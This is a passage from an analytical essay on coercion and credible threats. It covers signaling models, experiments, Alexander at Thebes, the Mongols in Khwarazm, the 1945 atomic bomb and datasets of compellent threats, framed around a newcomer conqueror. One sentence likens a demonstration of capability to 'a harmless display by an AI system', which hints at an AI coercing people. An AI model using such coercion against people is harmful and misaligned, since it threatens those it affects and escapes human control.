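Political scientists usually take their account of costly signals from Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). Leaders can sink costs by spending up front on something like a troop mobilization, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they fail to carry out the threat. Fearon's example of the second is audience costs, the penalties that a leader's own public imposes for backing down.

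Sunk costs make a threat credible by separating coercers who would carry it out from those who would not. Suppose an army needs a city as a base, values its surrender at 100, and would storm it if refused. A band of raiders values the surrender at only 30 and would never storm the city. The army holds a muster outside the walls that costs 40. Raiders who copied it would lose 10 even if the citizens believed them and surrendered, so citizens who see the muster can rule out raiders. A muster costing 20 would not rule them out, because raiders would gain 10 if it worked. The muster doesn't change the army's incentive to storm the city, since the 40 is already spent whether or not it attacks.

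Tying hands changes the coercer's later decision. Suppose a general would be 40 units worse off after storming a city than after marching away. The general swears in front of the officers to storm it, and breaking the oath would mean a loss of authority worth 50 units. Storming is now the better choice if the city resists, so the threat is credible even from a reluctant general. The general loses nothing by the oath if the city opens its gates.

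In Fearon's model, leaders who signal by sinking costs up front or by tying their hands never bluff, so they always respond if challenged. On average they do better by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war, presumably because a general who has sworn an oath can't easily back out if the city refuses. Fearon finds it puzzling that real leaders sometimes do bluff.

A stranger should find it easier to sink costs than to tie hands. The citizens can watch a muster from the wall, but to give the oath any weight, they would have to know that the officers heard it and that officers in this army turn on generals who break their word. Foreigners can read about an established government's press and parliament, but they know little about the politics of an unknown army.

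Governments have also tried to tie their hands by stationing soldiers where an attack would endanger them. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, gives the example of the West Berlin garrison, a tripwire too small to hold the city but likely to draw the United States into a war if anyone attacked it. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) argues that people exaggerate this effect. The deaths of a few soldiers will not necessarily make their country want to fight, and an attacker may accept the risk, seize the territory quickly and fortify it. According to the article, contingents large enough to shift the local balance of power are more promising.

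### Whether people respond to costs

Fearon's two kinds of signal differ both in when the government bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what it does next. Sunk costs fall now whatever happens, while tied-hands costs fall later and only if the government backs down. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds the other two combinations. Installment costs fall later whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs fall now, but the sender can offset them by carrying out the threat. Quek's example is someone who packs their bags during a quarrel, which makes the threat to move out more believable because part of the work is done. A siege tower is similar, because an army that has built one gets its value back only by attacking.

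Quek then tested all four on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless it withdrew from a disputed territory, and that X's signal had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly." They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These were the averages:

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
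|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | now, whatever happens | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | later, only if it backs down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | later, whatever happens | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | now, but gets it back by carrying out the threat | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

The rows start at different levels, probably because each group read different wording, so the useful comparisons are within rows. With sunk costs, tied hands and installments, a low-cost signal was no more persuasive than a free one. All three averages were slightly lower, though the differences could be due to chance. Quek connects the lower averages to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender lacks the resolve for a bigger one. A high cost made threats clearly more persuasive with sunk costs and tied hands, but not to a statistically significant degree with installments.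 Only reducible costs made threats more persuasive at both low and high cost.

If the result carries over to conquest, a newcomer who can afford only a small display should either build something useful for an attack or send a message and save the money. But Quek's respondents were bystanders judging invented countries, with nothing of their own at stake. In an earlier experiment of Quek's, in which people played a signaling game for real stakes, senders with more resolve sank more costs, but the people they threatened gave way equally often whether or not the sender had paid anything. In the newer study's sunk-cost group, 54 percent of those who read about a free threat still found it credible.

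### Changing the odds of winning

Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objects that hardly any military action is a pure sunk cost. Moving troops to a frontier costs money whether or not war follows, but it also raises the chance of winning, and a government that is more likely to win has more reason to fight. Mobilization therefore both sinks costs and ties the government's hands, even without an angry public at home.

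In Slantchev's model, when neither attackers nor defenders have a built-in advantage, each side's chance of victory is its share of all the forces that the two have mobilized. Suppose that taking the city is worth 100 to an army, that its losses from fighting amount to 40, and that the defenders have mobilized 100 units. An army of 50 units wins a third of the time, so an assault is worth 33 − 40 = −7, and the army does better to go home if the city refuses. An army of 100 wins half the time, so an assault is worth 50 − 40 = 10, and it attacks if the city refuses. It has already paid for the extra soldiers, so their cost doesn't affect this choice. The larger army's threat is more believable because the army is now better off carrying it out.

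A moderate mobilization can be worse than either none or a heavy one. Slantchev shows that, in equilibrium, a challenger who wants the territory only a little may not mobilize at all, and one who wants it very much may mobilize so heavily that the defender gives in. A challenger in between may mobilize enough to make its own attack worthwhile but too little to make the defender give in, which makes war certain. The two sides may fight even though neither is still uncertain about the other.

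Data from real crises support the emphasis on strength. In *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, Post and Sechser used new data on coercive threats to examine whether visible military moves help by tying a government's hands politically or by shifting the balance of power. They found that mobilizing during a crisis does make compellent threats more effective, probably because it changes the local military balance rather than because of its political effects.

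This suggests that targets respond to what an army could do to them at the time, which is encouraging for a newcomer, since targets can see its soldiers even if it has no track record. It doesn't follow that targets care only about ability, because in Slantchev's model a state with a stronger army is also more willing to fight. Governments that mobilize may also have cared more about the dispute beforehand, which would make their threats more effective even if targets ignored the size of the force. Slantchev concludes in *Military Threats* that military coercion takes substantial forces. Gunboats work only if they would matter in a real fight, and a powerful state may have to mobilize far more than the issue seems to deserve.

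### Breaking a threat into pieces

Schelling suggested breaking one large threat into a series of small ones. A donor who threatens to end all foreign aid at the first misuse of funds may not be believed, because ending it would hurt both sides. If the donor instead threatens to cut the aid a little for each small misuse, the threat is easy to carry out, and the donor has an obvious reason to carry it out the first few times, as a lesson. If the act to be prevented can't be divided, Schelling would attach the threat to the steps leading up to it. To deter someone from kicking a dog, for example, a coercer could threaten a modest punishment for each step toward the dog.

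The chain-store game shows why this can work. With b = 0.5 and a prior of 0.1, a single demand fails because 0.1 is below 0.5. But the coercer can split the demand into ten parts, each with a punishment a tenth as large. One opponent with known payoffs behaves like a series of separate opponents, so the city is then in the same position as the last ten cities in Kreps and Wilson's game. It yields the first seven parts and refuses the eighth, as the 18th of the 20 cities did.

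Both the demand and the punishment have to be divisible, which is a problem for an army that wants a city to open its gate, since the city can't comply in parts. Tribute is easier to divide, and a blockade imposes its punishment day by day. But the target can also divide its defiance into small steps. Citizens who deliver one cartload of grain late, and then two, may never do anything bad enough to justify an attack.

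Promises can be split into smaller ones too. If two parties each agree to give a million dollars to charity provided the other does, neither wants to pay first. If they divide the money into many small payments, each can test the other's good faith while risking little. A city could likewise pay an army one month's tribute for one month's peace. The citizens would then see how the army treats people who comply, which sacking a city cannot show them.

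### Thebes, 335 BC

Alexander of Macedon had a short track record when he destroyed Thebes. His father, Philip II, had beaten the Greek cities in 338 BC and put a garrison in the Theban citadel. After an assassin killed Philip in 336, Alexander marched south and every Greek state except Sparta submitted to him. The following year, while he was campaigning in the north, a false report of his death set off a Theban revolt, according to the Livius web page *Diodorus on the sack of Thebes*. The Athenian orator Demosthenes had been calling him a boy. In Plutarch's *Alexander* (1919 translation), he answers that he will show Demosthenes before the walls of Athens that he is a man.

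The Greeks doubted whether Alexander was alive, whether he was as formidable as his father, and whether he would really punish a major city. His arrival should have settled the first question, although the historian Arrian reports that Theban leaders insisted it must be some other Alexander. He demanded the surrender of two men and offered an amnesty to anyone who came over to him. The Thebans demanded two of his men in return and called on anyone who wanted to free Greece to join them. The Macedonians then stormed the city. By Diodorus's figures, they killed more than 6,000 people, captured more than 30,000 and lost over 500 soldiers. They razed the city, and Plutarch writes that Alexander did this mainly to frighten the Greeks into keeping quiet.

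Alexander's punishment of Thebes terrified other Greeks at first. Arrian's *The Anabasis of Alexander* describes their reactions. The Arcadians, who had already set out to help Thebes, condemned to death the men who had persuaded them to go. The Eleans took back exiles who were Alexander's friends, and the Aetolian tribes sent embassies to beg for pardon. In Athens, Theban refugees arrived during a religious festival, and the Athenians abandoned it and moved their belongings in from the countryside. They then sent ten ambassadors, all friends of Alexander, to congratulate him on his safe return and on punishing the Thebans.

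Alexander next demanded that Athens hand over Demosthenes and eight other men. The Athenians, who had just seen what he did to Thebes, refused and sent another embassy to plead for them. He dropped the demand, except that one of the nine, Charidemus, had to go into exile. Arrian suggests that Alexander may have respected Athens or may have wanted to set out for Asia without leaving distrust behind him. If he was in a hurry, he had less time to besiege Athens, and the Athenians may have realized this.

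The effect on the other Greeks lasted about four years. By 331 Sparta was leading a revolt while Alexander was deep in the Persian Empire. Livius' *Agis III* lists Elis and almost all the Arcadian and Achaean towns among Sparta's allies, so some of the people who had made amends in 335 were fighting again. Athens stayed out, but Alexander had released some Athenian prisoners to keep it out. His deputy Antipater was fighting a war in Thrace when the revolt began, and needed an army of at least 40,000 to crush it. After Alexander's death in 323, Athens led a larger revolt.

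Evidence of a coercer's ability goes out of date faster than evidence of its character. The Greeks learned in 335 BC that Alexander could take a great city and would destroy it. They did not learn whether Macedon could do it again while he was thousands of kilometers away, and the rebels of 331 had some reason to hope that it couldn't.

The sack of Thebes was also mixed evidence of Alexander's willingness to punish. Plutarch says Alexander wanted to please allies such as the Phocians and Plataeans, who had complained about Thebes. Müller, in *Alexander and Macedonian Relations with Thebes*, argues that terror alone is too simple an explanation, because the Macedonians also wanted the sympathy of Greeks who had suffered under Theban power. Soldiers from several neighboring towns joined in the killing, and Diodorus records that selling the captives raised 440 talents of silver. A city with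 fewer enemies nearby, or fewer people to sell, could reasonably think itself safer than Thebes.

A less destructive demonstration might have worked for a while. Alexander won submission without a siege when he marched south in 336 BC, but it lasted less than a year. Capturing Thebes and punishing only the leaders of the revolt would have proved his ability just as well, and he did spare priests, friends of Macedon and those who had voted against revolting. We can't know whether the Arcadians would have condemned their own leaders after a milder punishment.

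### News of the Mongols, 1215–20

Mongol armies invaded Khwarazm, an empire covering much of Central Asia and Iran, in 1219. Most of its townspeople had never seen a Mongol soldier, but its ruler, Muhammad, knew a good deal about the Mongols. Genghis Khan had been at war with the Jin dynasty of northern China since 1211 and had taken its capital, on the site of modern Beijing, in 1215. The Persian historian Juzjani wrote around 1260 that Muhammad sent an embassy east to find out whether the reports were true. Near the fallen capital, the envoys saw a white hill that they took for snow, then learned that it was made of the bones of the dead. The size of the hill may be exaggerated, but Muhammad had evidently sought news of the Mongols and received a frightening account.

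In 1218 Genghis Khan sent a caravan of about 450 Muslim traders to Otrar, a town on the Khwarazmian frontier, where the governor had them killed as spies. One escaped and took the story back. Genghis Khan demanded that Muhammad, the Khwarazmian ruler, hand over the governor, and Muhammad killed the envoy who brought the demand. Muhammad knew what had happened in China, but it had not convinced him to give way. A ruler with a large army, several thousand kilometers from Beijing, could think that the Jin had fought badly or that the Mongols would not come so far.

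People in Khwarazm could also have heard about towns that had not resisted. In 1218 the Mongols took over the neighboring realm of Qara Khitai, whose ruler had persecuted Muslims. Juvaini, a Persian historian who served the Mongols in the 1250s, writes that the Mongols announced freedom of worship there and asked the people of Kashgar for nothing except the fugitive ruler. This could reassure a Muslim town more than anything that had happened to the Jin.

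Once the invasion began, the news had a much shorter distance to travel. On the way to Bukhara in early 1220, Genghis Khan sent a Muslim officer into the small town of Zarnuq to explain what would happen if its people fought, and they surrendered with the army in view. Nur, the next town, also surrendered and paid a modest sum. Bukhara fell soon afterward. Juvaini tells of a man who escaped from there to Khurasan, in the west of the empire, and said only that the Mongols came, dug, burned, killed, looted and left.

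Refugees like this man spread word of the violence, as Xenophon's prisoners had, but a frightened refugee is better at describing a massacre than at explaining the terms on which a town was spared. Surrender wasn't safe for everyone either. Juvaini reports that at Samarkand the Mongols killed soldiers who had come over to them, so a garrison and the civilians around it could draw opposite lessons from the same news. Juvaini worked for the conquerors and had reasons to make surrender look wise.

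The Mongols did not need a demonstration to show Khwarazm that they could take walled cities, because their war in China had already shown it. That reputation, an army outside the wall and a messenger who spoke the language were enough to convince Zarnuq, but probably nothing short of an invasion would have convinced Muhammad.

### The atomic bomb, 1945

On July 26, 1945, ten days after the first test of an atomic bomb in New Mexico, the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration. It called on Japan to surrender or face "prompt and utter destruction," but did not mention the bomb. American bombers had already burned most of Japan's large cities, so Japanese leaders had no reason to think the phrase referred to anything new. The declaration also did not mention the future of the emperor, which mattered more to them than almost any of its terms.

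In June 1945, seven scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb at the University of Chicago, in a committee led by the physicist James Franck, proposed first exploding one in a desert or on a barren island in front of observers from all the United Nations. They worried mainly that a surprise attack on a city would destroy the trust the United States would need after the war to reach an international agreement on atomic weapons. They did not rule out using the bomb on Japan later, if Japan rejected an ultimatum and other nations approved.

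On June 16 the government's Scientific Panel, made up of the physicists Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, reported that it could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war." Officials had discussed the risk that the bomb would fail after a public announcement, or that the Japanese would shoot down the plane or move prisoners of war into the target area. An explosion over an empty place also might not impress men who were determined to fight. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later added that there were no bombs to waste.

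Ability and will are unusually easy to separate in this case. Japanese leaders can't have doubted that the United States would kill civilians in large numbers, since a single raid on Tokyo in March had killed around 100,000 people. They doubted, or didn't know, that it had a bomb of this kind. A harmless explosion gives evidence of ability but little evidence of will, and the same would be true of a harmless display by an AI system. Since the doubt here was about ability, Franck's proposal was a stronger way to coerce Japan than the panel allowed.

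The United States had only two atomic bombs ready to use in early August 1945. Exploding one over a desert as a demonstration would have used up half the stock, and the Japanese would still have had to wonder whether there was another. Even after Hiroshima, Admiral Soemu Toyoda, the chief of the naval general staff, argued that the Americans could not have enough radioactive material to keep making such attacks. He was partly right, since the next bomb would not have been ready until about a week after Nagasaki. The army minister, Korechika Anami, told the cabinet that the Americans might have a hundred bombs. That figure apparently came from a captured American pilot who knew nothing about the bomb and made it up.

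In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling writes that the political target of the Hiroshima bomb was "the survivors in Tokyo," and that the bombs' purpose was the shock and the promise of more. The first bomb alone was weak evidence that more would follow. The second, three days later, proved that the first had not been the only one, and it suggested that the United States could produce bombs faster than it actually could.

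It is hard to say how much either bomb persuaded Japan's leaders, because the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan in the same week. Japan had been hoping that the Soviets would help it negotiate a better peace. Instead, they declared war on August 8, and their troops entered Manchuria early on August 9, some hours before the attack on Nagasaki. Japan's six-member Supreme War Council met that morning and learned of Nagasaki during the meeting, but it remained split three against three over what conditions to attach to a surrender. The emperor broke the deadlock that night. His broadcast to the nation on August 15 mentioned a new and cruel bomb, while his message to the armed forces two days later mentioned the Soviet entry but not the bomb.

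Historians still disagree about whether the bomb or the Soviet attack mattered more to Japan's surrender. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives more weight to the attack, while Richard Frank and Sadao Asada give more to the bomb. If the Soviet attack was decisive, Franck's proposed explosion on an island, followed by the same attack, might also have ended the war. But three members of the council still held out for further conditions with one city destroyed and news of a second arriving, so an explosion on an island seems unlikely to have moved them by itself.

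Later governments have had less trouble proving that they own nuclear weapons, but this has not helped them much in coercing others. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 percent, a little below the 35 percent that Downes reported for compellence in general. *Standoffs*, a chapter on nuclear weapons in crisis bargaining, finds that states with nuclear superiority do no better at making compellent threats, and that their leaders often accept political defeat without trying to use that superiority. A government that already knows its opponent has the bomb would learn little from another test. It doubts that the opponent would use the bomb over the matter in dispute, and a test provides no evidence about that.

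## Why a credible threat can still fail

Citizens yield once the chance of punishment for refusing reaches b = s/L, but only if they trust the army's promise to spare those who yield. If they doubt that promise, they risk punishment whether or not they yield, and their doubt can cancel the army's gain from making its threat believable.

### What a doubtful promise costs

In the running example, the citizens lose 50 if they surrender to an army that keeps its word, and 100 if they resist and are punished. Suppose they think there is only a 60 percent chance that the army will keep its word, and that otherwise it will sack the city once the gates are open. Their expected loss from surrendering is then 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 70, so b rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Citizens who put the chance of punishment at 60 percent would have opened the gates to an army they trusted, but now they keep the gates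 shut.

If h is the chance that the army keeps its promise, then

b = 1 − h × (1 − s/L).

With complete trust (h = 1), this is the old formula. If the promise is worthless (h = 0), b is 1 whatever the army demands. No threat works then, because even citizens who are certain of a sack have no reason to prefer surrender, and any hope that the wall will hold is a reason to fight.

A higher b also makes a reputation harder to use. The table shows the chain-store game's threshold (b^n with n cities left) and its limit on punished refusals at different levels of trust. It assumes that the cities treat betrayal as a fixed risk, as they might if they blamed it on undisciplined soldiers.

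| Chance the army keeps its promise | Cost of surrender | b | Cities that must remain for the next one to surrender (prior 0.1) | Most refusals that a conqueror who always punishes can meet (prior 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 80% | 60 | 0.6 | 5 | 9 |
| 60% | 70 | 0.7 | 7 | 12 |
| 20% | 90 | 0.9 | 22 | 43 |
| 0% | 100 | 1 | no number is enough | no limit |

At 60 percent, 14 of the 20 cities surrender to a conqueror that has never harmed anyone, down from 17. A conqueror with a weak prior may have to sack twice as many cities, because citizens who fear betrayal need to be more certain of punishment before they surrender.

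Asking for less doesn't help much if the citizens distrust the army. With s = 10 and a demand for a tenth of everything, b is 0.1 when they trust the army completely. At 60 percent trust, b rises to 0.46, because most of their expected loss from surrendering comes from the risk of betrayal.

The army has to take the wall to punish a refusal, but once the city opens its gates, the army can betray it without having to take the wall. Suppose the citizens are sure that the army would attack if they refused, and think it would have an 80 percent chance of getting in. With s = 50, they surrender only if they think the army is at least 40 percent likely to keep its word.

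### Why people expect to be hurt anyway

In 1940 a German commander threatened to raze Rotterdam from the air, and ordered bombers to prepare so that the city would believe him. The city surrendered, but his order to call off the raid reached the air base late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives. The political scientist Reid Pauly tells this story in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his book on coercion. The commander seems to have meant to spare the city if it surrendered, but he lost control of the raid because he had readied the bombers to make his threat credible.

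Pauly's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) describes an "assurance dilemma" in which whatever a coercer does to strengthen a threat weakens the assurance that a target who complies won't be punished. Many scholars had treated this assurance as automatic, because punishing also hurts the coercer, who has no reason to do it after getting what it wants. Pauly gives several reasons a target might still expect punishment. The coercer may want a war and be using the demand as a pretext. It may have attached the same punishment to several demands, so that meeting one brings no relief. Its allies or factions at home may punish the target on their own. The concession may also reveal something that makes the coercer want more.

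Pauly's main cases are attempts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from building nuclear weapons. South Africa's leaders thought conceding on the weapons would bring no relief from sanctions, because other governments were also punishing them for apartheid. Saddam Hussein had little reason to let inspectors stay in Iraq. Pauly recounts in the book's introduction, *When Do Threats Work?*, that Saddam told his advisers in the 1990s that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

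A coercer can try to remove the reasons a credible threat might fail. Before the 2015 deal with Iran, American negotiators separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy, and new legislation limited how far Congress could interfere with lifting the nuclear sanctions. In 2003 the United States and Britain showed Libya how much they already knew about its program, so that it would not fear incriminating itself by confessing. An army outside a city could likewise name one price and keep away allies who want to plunder the city.

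Four cases with good archives can't show how often assurance decides the outcome. Nuclear programs are also a hard test, because a government that gives one up loses a means of defending itself. Pauly reports that Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, although nobody had tried to assure it. The concession was partial, and Iran hid some of the remaining work. A frightening enough threat can evidently win a partial concession without much assurance.

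People rarely pay when the coercer's promise is almost worthless. In May 2017 the WannaCry program locked the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. Victims had no good reason to think paying would get their files back, and the hackers made little effort to restore them. After a week about 300 had paid, just over 0.1 percent. Some of the others presumably had backups or nothing worth $300 on the machine, so distrust explains only part of the low rate.

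A threat is most reassuring when it loses its force once the target complies. In 2016 Turkey got billions of euros from the European Union by threatening to send refugees there. The money was for housing the refugees in Turkey, so paying it reduced the danger. Similarly, citizens need far less trust in an army that collects tribute at the gate than in one that wants to come in, because they can still defend the walls if it breaks its word.

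### Strength, restraint and belief in promises

The dilemma implies that strength should make a coercer's threats more believable and its promises less so. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested this in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, using a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. They asked each to act as a policy adviser in an imagined 2025 crisis in which China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader promises peaceful relations if the United States agrees and threatens "active measures" if it refuses. Experts in the story take the threat to mean provocations against American forces in the area.

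The experiment randomly varied two details. Some respondents read that the United States had military superiority in the region, and others that China did. Some read that China had kept to a 2020 agreement dividing another island chain with Vietnam, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then rated how likely China was to contest the American presence if the United States refused the demand, and how likely if the United States gave in. They also chose one of four answers to the demand, from accepting it to rejecting it at all costs. The table shows how much each detail changed the average answer. Both likelihood ratings are on scales from 0 to 4.

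| What respondents read | Belief in China's threat | Belief in China's promise | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is the stronger side | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its agreement with Vietnam | no change | +0.34 | −0.29 |

China's strength made its threat more believable and its promise less believable, as the theory predicts. The effect on the threat was larger, so respondents were more willing to give in to a strong China. China's record of restraint made its promise more believable without weakening its threat, and in the researchers' simulation it made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist. One agreement kept for five years was enough to produce this effect.

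Cebul and colleagues argue that the United States often fails to coerce weaker governments because of its strength. Their experiment doesn't show this, since strength helped the coercer. They point out that the typical respondent thought the threat was about as likely as not to be carried out, so extra strength could still make it more believable. If everyone already believes a threat, more strength might only damage the promise. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The respondents also had nothing at stake, and the islands in the story weren't American.

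### Opposite signals

A coercer has to give two conflicting impressions. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) describes how governments exaggerate their differences with the other side when they bargain, so that it will think them willing to fight. When they want to calm a suspicious neighbor, they exaggerate how compatible their aims are. A coercer has to present its aims as somewhere between these extremes. In the city's case, the citizens must believe that the army wants the city badly enough to storm it, but will want nothing more from them once inside.

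Yoder gives three reasons why calming people is usually harder than frightening them, and all three apply to a conqueror.

A growing army has good reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, because bad behavior would unite the cities against it. Its kindness to the first few cities is therefore poor evidence of how it will treat anyone once it is strong. Growth makes its threats more believable, however, since an army willing to fight now will be more willing later.

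Reassurance is also risky for a sincere government, because looking peaceful usually means giving up some military strength, which exposes it to third parties. A government that wants to look determined can build up its forces, which it would want for the fight anyway. A general who swears in front of the officers to storm a city will lose authority by backing down, but officers who hoped for plunder may be glad if the general breaks an oath to spare it.

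Finally, a coercer's motives are often unclear. Nazi Germany claimed in the 1930s that it was only reuniting ethnic Germans. Citizens who are told that an army needs their city only as a base for a war further west can't easily check this, and an army that wanted everything would say the same thing.

Yoder's argument rests on theory and on signals that earlier scholars identified, with no new data. It mostly concerns governments trying to reassure each other over many years. A promise to a city may be easier to keep believable, because the citizens mainly need it to hold until the army has moved on.

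### Whether a massacre destroys the promise

If an army sacks a city to prove that it punishes refusal, people may conclude that it kills everyone, whether or not they refuse. The political scientist Max Abrahms calls this the credibility paradox. As Cebul and colleagues summarize his argument, extreme violence by terrorists makes governments believe their threats, but also makes governments think the terrorists' aims must be so extreme that no concession would satisfy them.

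Whether this ruins a conqueror depends on which kinds of army the citizens think they might be facing. Suppose they see a 60 percent chance that the army is bluffing, a 30 percent chance that it is disciplined (it sacks cities that refuse and spares those that surrender), and a 10 percent chance that it is a horde that sacks every city. Refusing then brings a 40 percent chance of a sack. Surrendering brings a 10 percent chance, so the average loss from surrendering is 55 and b is 0.55. Since 0.40 is less than 0.55, the citizens refuse.

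Now the army sacks another city that refused. A bluffer would not have done this, so the chance that the army is disciplined rises to 75 percent and the chance that it is a horde to 25 percent. The citizens trust the promise less, and b rises to 0.625. But they are certain that the army would attack if they refused, so they surrender if they also think it can take their wall.

A credible threat can still fail if the wall is strong. Citizens who give the army only a 60 percent chance of getting in expect to lose 60 by refusing and 62.5 by surrendering, so they fight. Further sacks don't help, because a disciplined army and a horde would both carry them out, so they don't show which one the citizens face. Sparing a small town that surrendered would help. It would rule out the horde and bring the expected loss from surrendering back to 50, so the citizens would surrender.

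In this example, the newcomer needs to demonstrate both punishment and mercy. It must also be clear that people were spared because they surrendered, unlike at Samarkand, where changing sides did not save the soldiers. A horde that thinks ahead would spare the first town even if it planned to betray later ones, because mercy would encourage them to surrender. Citizens who suspect this can still take some comfort if the army has many cities left to take, because betraying one would discourage the rest from surrendering.

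### The next demand

An army can keep its promise and still come back the next year to demand more. A city that gives in once shows the army, and perhaps others, that it is willing to give in.

*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) explains why strong states' threats often fail by adding reputational loss to a standard model of crisis bargaining, in which one side makes a demand and the other yields or fights. A target that yields loses whatever it hands over and also damages its reputation, so it can expect further demands. A challenger who understands this can compensate the target with a side payment or ask for less, and then even a target that cares about its reputation will yield. Sechser argues that military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate this loss and so to offer too little.

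In the running example, suppose that yielding costs the citizens 50 directly and another 30 in later demands, and that they put the chance of a sack at 60 percent. They will refuse, since yielding costs 80 and refusing costs 60. The army thinks the reputation cost is only 10 and offers privileges worth 10 to make up for it. It expects the citizens to open the gates because yielding would then cost them 50. But yielding would still cost them 70, so they keep the gates shut. The threat fails because the army underestimated the cost of yielding, even though it correctly judged how much the citizens believed the threat.

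Sechser's example is Finland in 1939. The Soviet Union, worried about a German attack on Leningrad, demanded a naval base, islands and a change to the border. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes Soviet negotiators pointing at a map and repeatedly asking whether the Finns would perhaps give up this island. The Finns saw that the Soviets were trying to find out how much they would concede, and refused to cooperate. The Soviet Union invaded on November 30. After more than three months of war, Finland ceded more than the Soviets had originally demanded, but the war may have killed 127,000 Soviet soldiers. The Finns' fear of later demands looks reasonable in hindsight, because Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania let in Soviet garrisons that autumn and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer.

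In Sechser's account, a city refuses a demand to discourage later ones. Cebul and colleagues think the motive is often simpler, and that the city refuses because it expects later demands whatever it does, so it may as well keep what it has for as long as it can. This difference matters to the coercer because a side payment can make up for a damaged reputation but does little for citizens who expect the army to take the payment back.

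Strength can also make threats fail without any concern for reputation, because a strong coercer can risk demanding more. Sechser shows this in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* with a model in which a coercer demands part of something the target owns, and a refusal leads to a war whose winner takes all of it. Suppose the whole is worth 100 and each side would win half the time. The target's losses from the fighting would be either 10 or 30, and the coercer thinks the two equally likely. A target that would lose 10 gives up at most 60 to avoid war, and one that would lose 30 gives up at most 80. The coercer can ask for 60 and certainly get it, or ask for 80 and face a war half the time. If the coercer's own losses from the fighting would be 20, the larger demand is worth 55 on average, so it asks for 60. If they would be only 5, the larger demand is worth 62.5, so it asks for 80 and half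 its threats fail.

Coercion succeeds more often here against targets that look ready to fight, because the coercer asks them for less. If the coercer that would lose little in a war thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the target would lose only 10, asking for 80 has an expected value of 52. It asks for 60 instead and gets it.

### What 210 threats show

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 cases in which one government explicitly demanded that another change something material and threatened force if it refused. The target fully complied in 87 cases (41.4 percent).

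| Threats in which | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| the challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| the challenger spent less | 47 | 59.6% |
| the challenger mobilized or staged a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| it did neither | 48 | 12.5% |

The better-armed challengers did worse, as *Goliath's Curse* predicts. But challengers that made shows of force succeeded four times as often, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the assurance dilemma. If every step that strengthened a threat equally weakened the promise not to harm a target that complied, mobilizing wouldn't help. Troops on a border may frighten people without revealing much about how they would be treated after complying, whereas a massacre might.

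Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, used more than 200 coercive threats to test directly whether targets resist because they fear later demands. Targets gave in more readily when the coercer had limited means of challenging them again. According to Cebul and colleagues, targets resisted more when the coercer was nearby, could send its forces far afield, or had attacked them in the past. A nearby army also makes a threat easier to believe, which should make targets yield, so doubt about the threat is unlikely to explain their resistance. Still, Sechser acknowledges that the data can't prove that fear of later demands was the reason.

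A conqueror gains by appearing to have many cities still ahead of it, but each city is more willing to surrender if the conqueror seems unlikely to return there. An army passing through a long line of cities on its way elsewhere can meet both conditions, but one that settles nearby can't. A newcomer has the advantage of never having attacked the city before.

Strong and weak governments differ in which threats they choose to make. A weak government will probably threaten a stronger one only when it has special reason to expect success, which would raise the success rate of weak governments. A strong government may get its easiest concessions without an explicit threat, and Sechser counts only explicit threats. The 36 and 60 percent figures could therefore differ even if a coercer's strength never made its targets less willing to yield. The same problem affects the figures on shows of force.

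Success is also hard to code. Sechser counts partial compliance as failure, along with cases where the challenger later took what it wanted by force, as the Soviet Union did in Finland. According to Pauly, American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time by different scholars' counts. Some threats weren't meant to succeed. Austria-Hungary hoped that Serbia would reject its ultimatum in 1914. That case is too early for Sechser's dataset, but he deliberately includes later threats that may have been pretexts, because targets couldn't be sure at the time whether they were.

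The dataset records whether the target complied and whether the challenger used force during the episode, but not whether the challenger kept its word afterward. In 2003, two years after the data end, Libya decided to give up its weapons programs. That would count as a success for the coercers if it met their demands in full. In 2011 American and British aircraft helped overthrow the Libyan government. In 2018 North Korean state media said that the United States had coaxed Libya to "disarm itself and then swallowed it up by force."

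## Whether past conduct changes what targets believe

North Korea's remark about Libya suggests that it had studied what happened to another target. The remark could also have been an excuse from a government that meant to keep its weapons regardless of what happened in Libya. The chain-store models assume that targets learn from earlier cases. Economists have tested this assumption by paying people to play the games, while political scientists have studied past crises and reached conflicting conclusions.

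### Borrowers and lenders

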